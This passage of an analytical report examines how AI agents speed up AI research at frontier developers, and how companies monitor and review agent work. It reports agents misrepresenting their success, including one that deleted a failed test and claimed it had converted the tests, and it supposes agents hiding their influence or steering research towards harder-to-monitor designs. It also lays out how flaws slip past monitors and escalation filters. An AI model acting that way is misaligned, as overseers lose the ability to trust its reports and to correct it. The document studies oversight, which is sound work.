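These weights are guesses. Redwood Research also considers labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, which would put the speed-up needed for a doubling at about 3.7 and 21 respectively. Anthropic has suggested that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 if the observed uplift was four. Redwood Research is very sceptical of that figure, but Anthropic hasn't published its model, so outsiders can't tell why the estimates differ.

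The table applies Redwood Research's central weights to the estimates of labour speed-up, with no extra computing power.

| Estimate | Period or model | Labour speed-up | Implied pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess | Mythos Preview | 1.55 | 1.2 times |
| Kwa's central estimate | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's staff poll | March 2026 | 4 | 1.8 times |
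| Anthropic's Slack polls | October 2026 | 12 | 2.9 times |

The conversion helps explain how Anthropic could say in April that AI's effect was "well short of" a doubling of overall progress while its researchers reported a fourfold gain. The table has no row for the eightfold code figure because it measures only one kind of output, and Kwa's estimate already draws on it.

### METR's measurement of progress at Anthropic

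The other way to estimate the pace is to measure how quickly the models improve. For its November assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They didn't try out the unreleased models.

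METR reported that the pace in October 2026 was double that of March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the team, but not all, agreed on this figure, and METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a pace 1.3 times or three times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, designed the original index. METR fitted a trend to the scores in Anthropic's version and found that they had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

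The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa explains, it leaves out the choice of which models to include, and other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

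In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change in pace, but that the newer unreleased models rule this out. A smaller lasting change is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong commenter dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well.

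METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. That share is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the figure. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate.

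Another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist, offers a different explanation in a comment thread begun in 2024. Anthropic may simply have switched to reasoning models later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced these models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic's progress showed no such change until late 2025, when it sped up by a similar factor.

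This is a serious alternative explanation for the first months of the acceleration, and it fits METR's view that other factors mattered then. If it is right, Anthropic's progress was unusually slow during METR's baseline period, and part of the doubling was catching up. It is harder to judge whether this explains the pace in October 2026, because METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the recent gain are redacted.

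Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, assumes the doubling is accurate and estimates how much labour must speed up to produce it. Better methods are only one source of progress, so they would have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding them, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the pace takes a growing speed-up, and Cotra estimates that labour would need to speed up about ten times today. That is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but the match is weak evidence because the polls are informal and Cotra's figure depends on several guesses.

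On Cotra's reading, Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. The company wrote in a filing for its planned share listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, with a wide range on both sides, so it can't establish whether Anthropic has crossed it. The comparison periods may also differ, since the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and METR's baseline may not be the fastest such period.

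### What agents achieve with little human direction

Two tests that gave agents little human direction suggest that the gains still depend heavily on people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models can invent a training method as good as one that people recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose models with no prior exposure to the paper and let them run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human method's gain, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

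This result is consistent with METR's estimate. Epoch AI tested whether agents can invent a method by themselves, while METR estimated progress at a company where people choose problems and use agents to pursue them. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". Epoch AI's test used only one published method for comparison, and an agent might do better on another problem.

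In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Most tests of AI research use tasks whose success is easy to verify, a limit that *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also stresses. Such tests would probably have missed this failure. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail this way, but they show that agents can complete all the coding without producing a result that experts accept.

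## Who chooses what the research pursues

In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, people gave the agents their research questions. Frontier developers work in much the same way. Senior staff decide what the research is for, and agents do a growing share of the work. But agents also propose experiments, summarise results and make much of the next model's training material, so they influence choices that people formally make.

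### Priorities, computing power and written values

How a company divides its computing power is a better guide to its research priorities than its public statements. Leaders set direction most visibly when they announce a priority, as OpenAI did with its plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But research teams compete for a limited supply of chips, and an idea that gets none can't be pursued, even if leaders support it publicly.

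Anthropic has published the share of its AI research and development computing power that goes to safety research. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, that share was about 6% between 13 and 20 July 2026. Within the research and development that AI leads, it was about 12%.

Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because they exclude work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the separate computing power that runs its safety classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous use. It also points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than frontier training, so the share doesn't measure overall effort.

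One week is also a short sample. If a large training run doubled the total the following week, the safety share would fall to 3% even if the amount of safety work stayed the same. A series of figures using the same definitions would be much better evidence of priorities than a single figure.

Behaviour documents set the target for the training that shapes a model's conduct. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people want. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance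 on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it intends to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

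People at both companies write the target, but neither text can cover every case. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to clear space on a shared disk, and the largest files belong to another team. Under Microsoft's ranking, the agent has to give up the task if it can finish only by breaking a rule, but it still has to recognise that deleting those files would break one. Under OpenAI's values, the agent has to work out what the engineer would want.

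During training, a second model may judge whether the agent got this right. If AI does most of this grading, as Pachocki describes, the grader's interpretation of the document becomes part of what the next model learns. OpenAI's staff chose the word "care", but a grading model may repeatedly decide which of two answers shows more of it. Staff can correct the grader if they read enough of its decisions to notice a pattern.

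### How agents influence the choice

Agents affect the direction of research most directly when they suggest what to try. Suppose an agent reads the results of 200 earlier experiments and proposes five new ones, and a researcher picks two. The researcher made the final decision, but the agent chose the five options. If the agent favours small variations on past successes, the research will gradually narrow even though no one decided it should.

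An agent's summary of an experiment also affects what researchers pursue next. One employee quoted by Anthropic says that people now have the ideas, while models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. A researcher who reads that a technique "gave no clear benefit" will probably drop it, even though a different test or a longer training run might have shown a clear benefit.

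Training data and rewards influence what the research pursues more slowly, by changing the next model. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The method works less well when nobody can say exactly what counts as success, or when the answer takes a long time to arrive, as with the choice of a new research direction.

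An AI agent asked to write a thousand training tasks will probably find it easier to write ones with checkable answers, such as coding problems. The next model then gets more practice at coding than at judgement, even if the company's leaders asked for better judgement. Chan and colleagues raise a related concern that AI may speed up safety research less than capability research, because safety is harder to measure.

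### A scale for how much AI does

To track this influence, a company needs a list of research tasks and a way to rate AI's part in each. Economists already break ordinary jobs into tasks using O\*NET, an American database of about 1,000 occupations. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Denain, Kwon and Ho argue that O\*NET's descriptions are too vague for AI research. For example, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software" covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

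They listed more than 60 tasks in six categories and proposed rating each on a scale from 0 to 5. The table gives the scale, with an invented example of each level for one direction-setting task.

| Level | AI's part in a task | Example: choosing the next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AL0: no involvement | AI adds nothing | A researcher chooses from their own notes |
| AL1: marginal | AI occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | A researcher asks a chatbot for a few ideas |
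| AL2: assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | An agent tabulates past results; the researcher proposes and chooses |
| AL3: collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | An agent drafts three designs from the researcher's outline; the researcher combines two |
| AL4: leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | Asked for "better reasoning", an agent picks an experiment; the researcher approves it |
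| AL5: autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement | An agent picks an experiment and starts it |

The step from AL3 to AL4 matters most for control of research. At AL3 a person makes the choices along the way, while at AL4 the person mainly approves or corrects an agent's choices. A person still supplies the goal, so a high rating on a coding task has little bearing on who decides what to study. The same rating on the task in the table's last column would mean that agents normally pick the experiments.

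Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Because people disagree about how soon AI could take over tasks that involve research taste, it tried to divide those tasks especially finely, for example by listing the decision to scale up a particular post-training recipe. It also warns that future AI systems might do research in ways that don't resemble current human work at all, which a list of today's tasks would miss.

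### Anthropic's index, step by step

Anthropic adopted this scale for the R&D Automation Index that it published in September 2026. IT之家 describes four steps:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It organised them into a taxonomy of 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level.
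3. Claude investigated how each kind of task gets done and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, assigned the automation levels.

Anthropic used this method to estimate that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" (AL3) or above, and none was fully autonomous, so more than 64% was at exactly AL3, one level below "leads".

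The rise may look more sudden than the underlying change was. If agents had been taking on slightly larger parts of many tasks each month, those tasks would have stayed at AL3 for a while and then crossed into AL4 around the same time. The share could jump again in the same way. A change within AL3, such as an agent preparing most of the options instead of a few, wouldn't affect the 26% figure.

Calculating a percentage of "work" also requires giving each task a weight. If the 378 most detailed categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them, and a category that takes one person an afternoon would count as much as one that occupies a whole team. Weighting by staff hours or computing power could produce a very different figure from the same ratings.

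The sample may also overstate what agents contributed, because it relies on written records. An agent logs every step, while a researcher who changes the plan over lunch may leave nothing in writing, so someone reconstructing the project from documents could credit the agent with the researcher's idea. The comparison with February also depends on how Anthropic treated tasks that were common in one month and rare in the other.

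The most obvious weakness is that Claude rates its own role. A separate judge gives some protection against one-off errors, but two versions of Claude probably share habits from training. If both tend to accept an agent's account of its own work, the first will overstate Claude's initiative and the second won't correct it. A model with a reason to hide its influence could understate it. That error would be more dangerous, because the company would believe people had more control than they did.

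A judge's errors can distort the figure even if the judge isn't biased. Suppose agents lead 20% of tasks, and the judge puts 10% of tasks on the wrong side of the line between AL3 and AL4, with the same error rate in both directions. Out of 100 tasks, it would correctly identify 18 of the 20 that agents lead and wrongly add eight of the other 80, so it would classify exactly 26% as AI-led.

February's result partly eases this worry, because a judge that wrongly promoted a tenth of all tasks would have produced a figure of at least 10% then, and Anthropic reported less than 1%. But many tasks were probably less borderline in February and so easier to rate, which means the error rate could have been higher in August. It seems safe to conclude that agents took over the lead in a good deal of work between February and August, though the exact share is much less certain.

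Anthropic describes the index as a prototype. In a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, Park (2026) writes that outside verification would need a common method across companies and checks on the judge by a third party or another company's model. People could also rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's answers. They would make mistakes too, perhaps by exaggerating their own contribution, but probably not the same mistakes as Claude.

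### What an average can hide

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't show where in the company agents lead. In the invented example below, two companies both have five lines of research, with 20 equally weighted tasks in each line, and agents lead 26 of the 100 tasks at each company.

| Line of research | Tasks led by AI, company A | Tasks led by AI, company B |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
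| Training efficiency | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Reward design | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Evaluation | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Safety research | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

At company A, people lead most of the work in every line of research and would have many chances to notice if an agent's choices were taking it in an odd direction. At company B, agents lead every step of reward design, which determines what behaviour the next model learns. They propose the rewards, test them, interpret the results and draft the recommendation. A person approves each output, so none of the tasks is fully autonomous. But that person may never have worked out an alternative, and the request for each new task may follow from a conclusion an agent reached in the previous one.

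Both companies could publish the same figure, 26%. A breakdown by line of research would show how they differ, and so would the highest share in any one line. Ratings for the tasks that involve choosing what to study would be even more useful, because these tasks are probably a small fraction of the list and barely affect the average.

A second measure, which needs no ratings, could be the computing power that agents may use for experiments no person requested or approved. This allowance measures authority rather than skill, because even a mediocre agent can decide what the company investigates if its allowance is large. Without an allowance, an agent can only make suggestions, however good its ideas are. A company could read the allowance from its job scheduler's settings and logs, without asking a model to judge who led the work.

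The company would have to track the total computing time its agents use, as well as limiting each agent. If a company with 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic runs, let each one use a single chip for an hour a day without asking, the agents could keep 1,250 chips running around the clock. Doubling the number of agents would double that total under the same rule.

This measure also has gaps. An agent could make an important change, such as adjusting a data filter, with very little computing power. The total would also fall to zero if a manager approved every request without reading it, even though the manager had chosen nothing. The measure is most useful alongside the automation levels, because a company where both are high in the same line of research has handed much of the direction of that research to AI agents.

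Chan and colleagues propose that companies track the permissions that AI systems hold and the distribution of computing power. They consider permission lists one of the easiest ways to start tracking how automation affects oversight. Anthropic already seems to have some of the necessary data, because it separately calculated how much of the computing power for AI-led research went to safety. If safety research took 12% of the computing power for AI-led work but 6% of the total, AI-led work can't have used much more than half of the total. Some of that must have gone to experiments that people asked for, so the share that agents could use without being asked was probably smaller.

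### Two experiments on research judgement

An agent's allowance should depend on how well it chooses. Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose, using real coding sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic found a point where the researcher took a direction that led the work off course before it recovered. It then showed various Claude models only the session up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

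Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice at 51% of the 129 moments. Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026. With so few moments, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way on each figure, so the 13-point improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

Anthropic says it chose moments where the researcher could have done better, so the test doesn't compare human and model judgement on equal terms. This makes 51% a rather low score, since the model was only about as good as choices that Anthropic had picked because they went badly. Anthropic didn't test the moments when people chose well. If researchers went wrong at ten of every 100 decisions, a model that improved on six of those ten but chose worse at seven of the other 90 would do more harm than good, assuming that all the decisions mattered equally.

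Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge knew where the researcher's choice had led but had to imagine how the alternative would have turned out. An untested idea can easily look better than one with a known flaw. The judge may also have favoured reasoning that resembled its own. Anthropic calls the finding an early signal, which seems right. It is stronger evidence that suggestions improve with newer models than that these models make better suggestions than people.

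A more ambitious experiment, also published in April 2026, had agents run a whole safety project. The question was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured success on a scale with a floor and a ceiling. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did alone, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. The share of the gap recovered was then:

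share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a result of 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed and tested hypotheses, designed every experiment themselves, and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel.

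Two people working 40 hours each would put in 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. This difference may not matter to a company, because it can run many agents at once and $18,000 is a modest research budget. It matters more when comparing their judgement, because agents that try ten times as many ideas could win even if their ideas were worse on average. The agents' result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so their methods may have suited the particular test more than the general problem.

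The researchers did a large part of the intellectual work by choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules, although Anthropic describes direction-setting as the only meaningful role that people played. They turned a vague worry about supervising stronger models into a score between a floor and a ceiling. Agents could then try one idea after another and see immediately whether the score rose, but few research questions come with a score like that.

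METR has since tested models on something close to the part of the work that people kept. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November results on tasks relevant to AI research. In one task, models had to design new evaluations, which meant deciding what was worth measuring and how. METR's staff scored the designs and found none useful, Newsroom America reports. The staff's own taste may have influenced their scores, but there is hardly any other standard for a task like this. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

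### Whether the choice of problems goes next

Before agents wrote much of the code, Owen (2024) interviewed researchers for *Automation of AI R&D* about which parts of their work AI would take over. They considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and pointed to AI's difficulties with reasoning, novelty and reliability. So far, automation has followed that order. Anthropic still sees people as having an advantage in research taste, which includes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end.

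On one view, people still do the most important part, which is choosing which ideas to pursue. An agent can test a thousand variations of a poor idea, but unless someone chooses a better one, the company will only fail faster. Anthropic admits that it is unclear whether current training methods can produce this kind of judgement. But it replies that great new ideas come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at this. Even if they never acquire good judgement, each researcher could direct much more work than before.

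Anthropic also suggests that models may eventually learn taste, as they have learned other skills they once lacked. On its most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, as judged by another Claude. A person still supplied the goal in those tasks, so the results show that Claude has become better at finding a method but are weaker evidence about its choice of goals.

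Pistillo and colleagues expect decision-making to be the next function that companies hand to agents. They agree that people still set the higher-level direction, but argue that competition will make this hard to sustain because, by Amdahl's law, each human step a company removes brings a larger gain than the last. They cite the growth in AI-led work and the safety project as early signs. They report that frontier developers expect to complete the handoff between 2027 and 2028.

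The incentive is real, but the early signs are less convincing. Most of the growth in AI-led work could have come from tasks that people assigned, and people chose the question in the safety project. METR's failed evaluation designs are more direct evidence about choosing what to study, and they weigh against those early signs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of six models met its standard for an employee on Epoch AI's own work tasks in a November 2026 test. That result also weighs against the early signs, although the test covered more than research judgement. People still seem to have the deciding say over which problems to study, but they already share the choice of the next experiment with AI systems to a much greater extent.

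Pistillo and colleagues have a stronger case if companies let agents direct research without ever making that decision. A researcher who spends ten hours a week choosing five experiments can give each two hours of thought. If agents can now run 50, each gets 12 minutes, and the easiest course is to accept most of the agents' list. The researcher still has full authority, and the agents may have no better taste than before, but the agents now choose most of the experiments. Anthropic points out that each person steers far more work, which speeds up research but could also cause this shift.

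Pistillo and colleagues warn that an agent whose aims differ from the company's could steer research towards model designs that are harder to monitor, or favour safety experiments that use up resources and achieve little. They expect such choices to be harder to spot than faults in narrower tasks, since a reviewer can run a program to see if it works but may wait months to learn whether a line of research was worthwhile. A company could check for this kind of drift fairly easily by asking some of its researchers, before they see the agents' list of experiments, to write down the ones they would run. It could then record how often the two lists differ and which one the researchers follow.

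## How people review work that AI agents produce

A researcher who chooses every experiment still has to check whether the agents carried them out properly. Frontier developers do this through code review, which examines what an agent made, and a separate safety review, which examines how the agent behaved while making it. The most striking published figures on human review concern safety review, but readers can easily mistake them for figures about code.

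### From an agent's action to a remedy

In the earlier invented example, an agent writes a data filter that discards good medical text because the pages are full of numbers. The agent proposes adding the filter to the shared codebase. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they can merge. An engineer or another agent fixes the real faults it finds and dismisses the false alarms. The engineer then approves the change, perhaps after a close reading or just a glance. If the filter causes trouble later, the engineer can remove it by reverting the change.

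The agent's session also leaves a log of its actions, called a transcript or trajectory. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes what companies do with these logs. A separate AI model, the monitor, reads them and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and choose a response, such as dismissing the flag, stopping the agent or changing its permissions. This monitoring is called offline because it happens after the agent has acted. At Anthropic, further automated steps filter and summarise the flags before a person sees any of them.

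Each kind of review can miss problems that the other would catch. The log of the data filter would show an agent doing what someone asked, so the monitor would have no reason to flag it. An agent that opened files it wasn't supposed to read could still submit flawless code.

### How much of the activity people read

At Anthropic, with its 30,000 or so agents, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. People read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues use these figures to estimate how much of all agent activity people review. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but it reports that the monitors flag one or two in every thousand. If 100,000 flags are two in every thousand, there are 50 million transcripts a week. If they are one in every thousand, there are 100 million. The share that people read is then:

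50 / 50,000,000 = 0.0001%

50 / 100,000,000 = 0.00005%

That is between one in a million and one in two million.

OpenAI published figures for its own monitor in March 2026. According to the technology news site IT Brief UK, the monitor had covered tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to safety and security staff, and none triggered the highest level. Pistillo and colleagues give OpenAI's alert rate as 0.001% to 0.01%, which matches 1,000 alerts in 100 million to 10 million trajectories. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's tests, so the rate of genuine cases was lower.

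These rates leave out code review and the corrections engineers make while watching an agent's session, so they don't mean that people read only a millionth of the code. The transcripts also seem to be short. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents produced all of them, each agent would produce 10 to 20 an hour, so a typical transcript would cover three to six minutes of work.

A tiny rate of human review would be acceptable if the monitors and filters reliably picked out the cases that matter, but the percentages don't show whether they do. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others they had not. This is good evidence about problems people notice, but not about problems that both the staff and the monitor missed. Some activity also isn't monitored, since Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform and OpenAI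 monitors most settings, but not all.

### The oversight gap

Whether 50 transcripts a week is too few depends on how many need reading. Chan and colleagues express this as an oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

They distinguish both quantities from oversight capacity, meaning the expertise, staff time and tools a company could use. A company can have plenty of capacity and leave it unused because review costs money or slows the work.

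The definition has no unit, so it is more useful for organising the question than for calculating an answer, but hours of careful checking can serve as a unit. For example, a company that needs 1,000 hours of checking a week and gets 600 has a gap of 400. If its agents triple their output, the need rises to 3,000 hours. If better tools also let staff check twice as much as before, they do the equivalent of 1,200 hours, and the gap grows to 1,800 even though the amount of oversight has doubled. If the new agents also made so few mistakes that each piece of work needed only half the checking, the need would fall to 1,500 hours and the gap to 300, less than the original 400.

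Automation can narrow the gap by freeing researchers' time and producing better tools for checking work. A company can also watch agents continuously, whereas human staff would not accept being watched that way. More capable agents may also make fewer errors than people.

AI agents produce more work per hour that needs checking, and their mistakes may be harder for people to spot. If a company employs fewer researchers because it uses agents, it has fewer people to check the work. Each decision may also matter more, because faster research could make the next model a bigger jump in capability.

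Chan and colleagues also worry that people who stop doing hands-on work will lose the detailed knowledge they need to recognise errors. Some experimental evidence supports this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code, without saving much time on average. Those developers were new to the library, so the result may not apply to people who have maintained a training system for years, but it is more worrying for those who will replace them.

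*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own staff, reports that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. One employee in the study described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", a remark that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes and uses as a title.

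Staff have responded by putting more effort into managing agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Some of the time that automation frees therefore seems to go back into oversight, although meta-work also includes building tools and organising agents. Over a longer period, the share of junior employees in technical departments fell from 21% to 14%. People often learn a system by fixing small things in it, so Anthropic may later have fewer reviewers who know its code from having worked on it.

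The logs may also become less useful, so a company could read as many transcripts as before and learn less from them. The UK AI Security Institute tracks the properties that allow a monitor to catch an agent doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's tests of frontier models, which indicate that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than it expected.

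This suggests the gap has probably widened during 2026. But nobody has published a measure of the oversight needed, and a large fall in agents' error rates could have offset much of the growth in their output.

### What AI reviewers catch

If people can't read everything AI agents produce, AI reviewers have to do most of the reading, and there is a decent case for letting them. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past code changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. The engineers who wrote the code, and whatever checks Anthropic used at the time, had missed these bugs.

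The analysis doesn't account for false alarms. If the reviewer flagged 50 harmless issues for every real bug, engineers might have learned to ignore it. The analysis also covered code that Anthropic credits to its engineers, but Claude now writes most of the code they merge. A reviewer may do worse on code written by a model similar to itself.

The share of changes that a company later reverts is another clue to whether its review works. Suppose a firm orders its developers to double their output with AI, and pull requests double while the share reverted stays the same. Review would then seem to have kept up, at least well enough to keep the rate of obvious failures from rising.

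If the share of changes that are bad stays constant while the number of changes doubles, the number of bad changes doubles too. If the firm used to revert 20 of 1,000 changes, it would now revert 40 of 2,000, and each one can break something before anyone removes it. Developers under orders to double their pull requests may also have split their work into smaller pieces, which are less likely to fail individually. And a firm reverts only the bad changes that somebody notices. It would probably never revert the data filter, because training a model on less medical text doesn't make anything crash.

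Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of strain in leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had risen while people wrote fewer review comments per line. The rate was far lower for automated accounts that submit changes in bulk. Fewer comments could mean that the code has improved and needs less discussion, or that reviewers have stopped reading closely.

A second AI reviewer helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Two reviewers that each miss 30% of faults would together miss 9% if their mistakes were independent, but still 30% if they always missed the same faults. Two versions of Claude probably fall between these extremes. Using another company's model as the second reviewer might help, though all frontier models learn from much of the same text.

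Engineers also rely on agents to report what the agents did, and these reports are sometimes wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of the 8,600 real coding sessions that Transluce, a research organisation, examined. In one case, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. The sessions came from a public collection and Transluce's own work, so the rate inside frontier developers may differ. At 2%, an engineer who accepted agents' reports on 50 sessions a week without checking them would be badly misled about once a week.

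### Testing reviewers with planted flaws

A company could measure its review process by planting a flaw and seeing whether a person ends up recognising it. Four things have to happen. The monitor has to cover the activity, detect the flaw, and raise a flag that the automated filters escalate to a person, who then has to recognise the problem. The chance that all four happen is:

P = coverage × detection × escalation × recognition

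Each factor is the chance that its step succeeds if all the earlier steps have succeeded. With invented values of 0.95, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, P is about 34%. The table shows what happens to 100 planted flaws at each step.

| Step | Chance of success | Flaws remaining | Flaws lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the monitor reads the log | 0.95 | 95 | 5 |
| Detection: the monitor flags the flaw | 0.80 | 76 | 19 |
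| Escalation: the filters pass the flag to a person | 0.50 | 38 | 38 |
| Recognition: the person sees that the flaw is real | 0.90 | 34 | 4 |

Although the human reader is excellent, two-thirds of the flaws get through. A perfect reader would raise the share caught to only 38%, while increasing the escalation rate from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise it to 62%. A company that hired better reviewers without examining its filters would waste most of the money it spent on them.

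At Anthropic, people read one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. If the filters chose those transcripts at random, the escalation value would be 0.0005, and the other values in the table would give an overall chance of about one in 3,000. The filters surely do much better than that, but the overall chance depends heavily on how much better. In a passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote, Anthropic acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarising and human review steps.

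Reviewers have more chances to catch an agent that repeats the same misbehaviour. If each attempt had an independent 34% chance of discovery, reviewers would notice at least one of three attempts about 71% of the time. Repeated attempts help less when reviewers miss the same kinds of flaw each time. If five kinds of flaw are equally common, a monitor that always catches four and never catches the fifth has an average detection rate of 80%, but an agent could repeat the fifth kind indefinitely without being flagged.

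Pistillo and colleagues propose seeded-flaw tests, which plant known flaws in real work to measure how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. A planted flaw could be a code change containing a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. The testers would keep a private list of the flaws, record the stage at which each one drops out of review, and remove any that remain before they can do harm.

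Other industries already check people's work by inserting cases with known answers. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds to measure how often the screeners spot them. US clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patient samples, and face sanctions if they don't.

AI companies have begun to test their monitors in a similar way. OpenAI and Anthropic use transcripts that testers construct to contain a harmful action, which GovAI calls synthetic attacks. Apollo Research has also tested automated reviewers at both companies. But Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers who receive the flags, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for those reviewers as future work.

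Testers could easily inflate a single score by using obvious flaws. They would need to fix the difficulty in advance, ideally with an outsider choosing the flaws, and publish results for each step as well as the total. They would also need more than 100 flaws for a company to tell a small improvement from luck, because with 100, a result of 34% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

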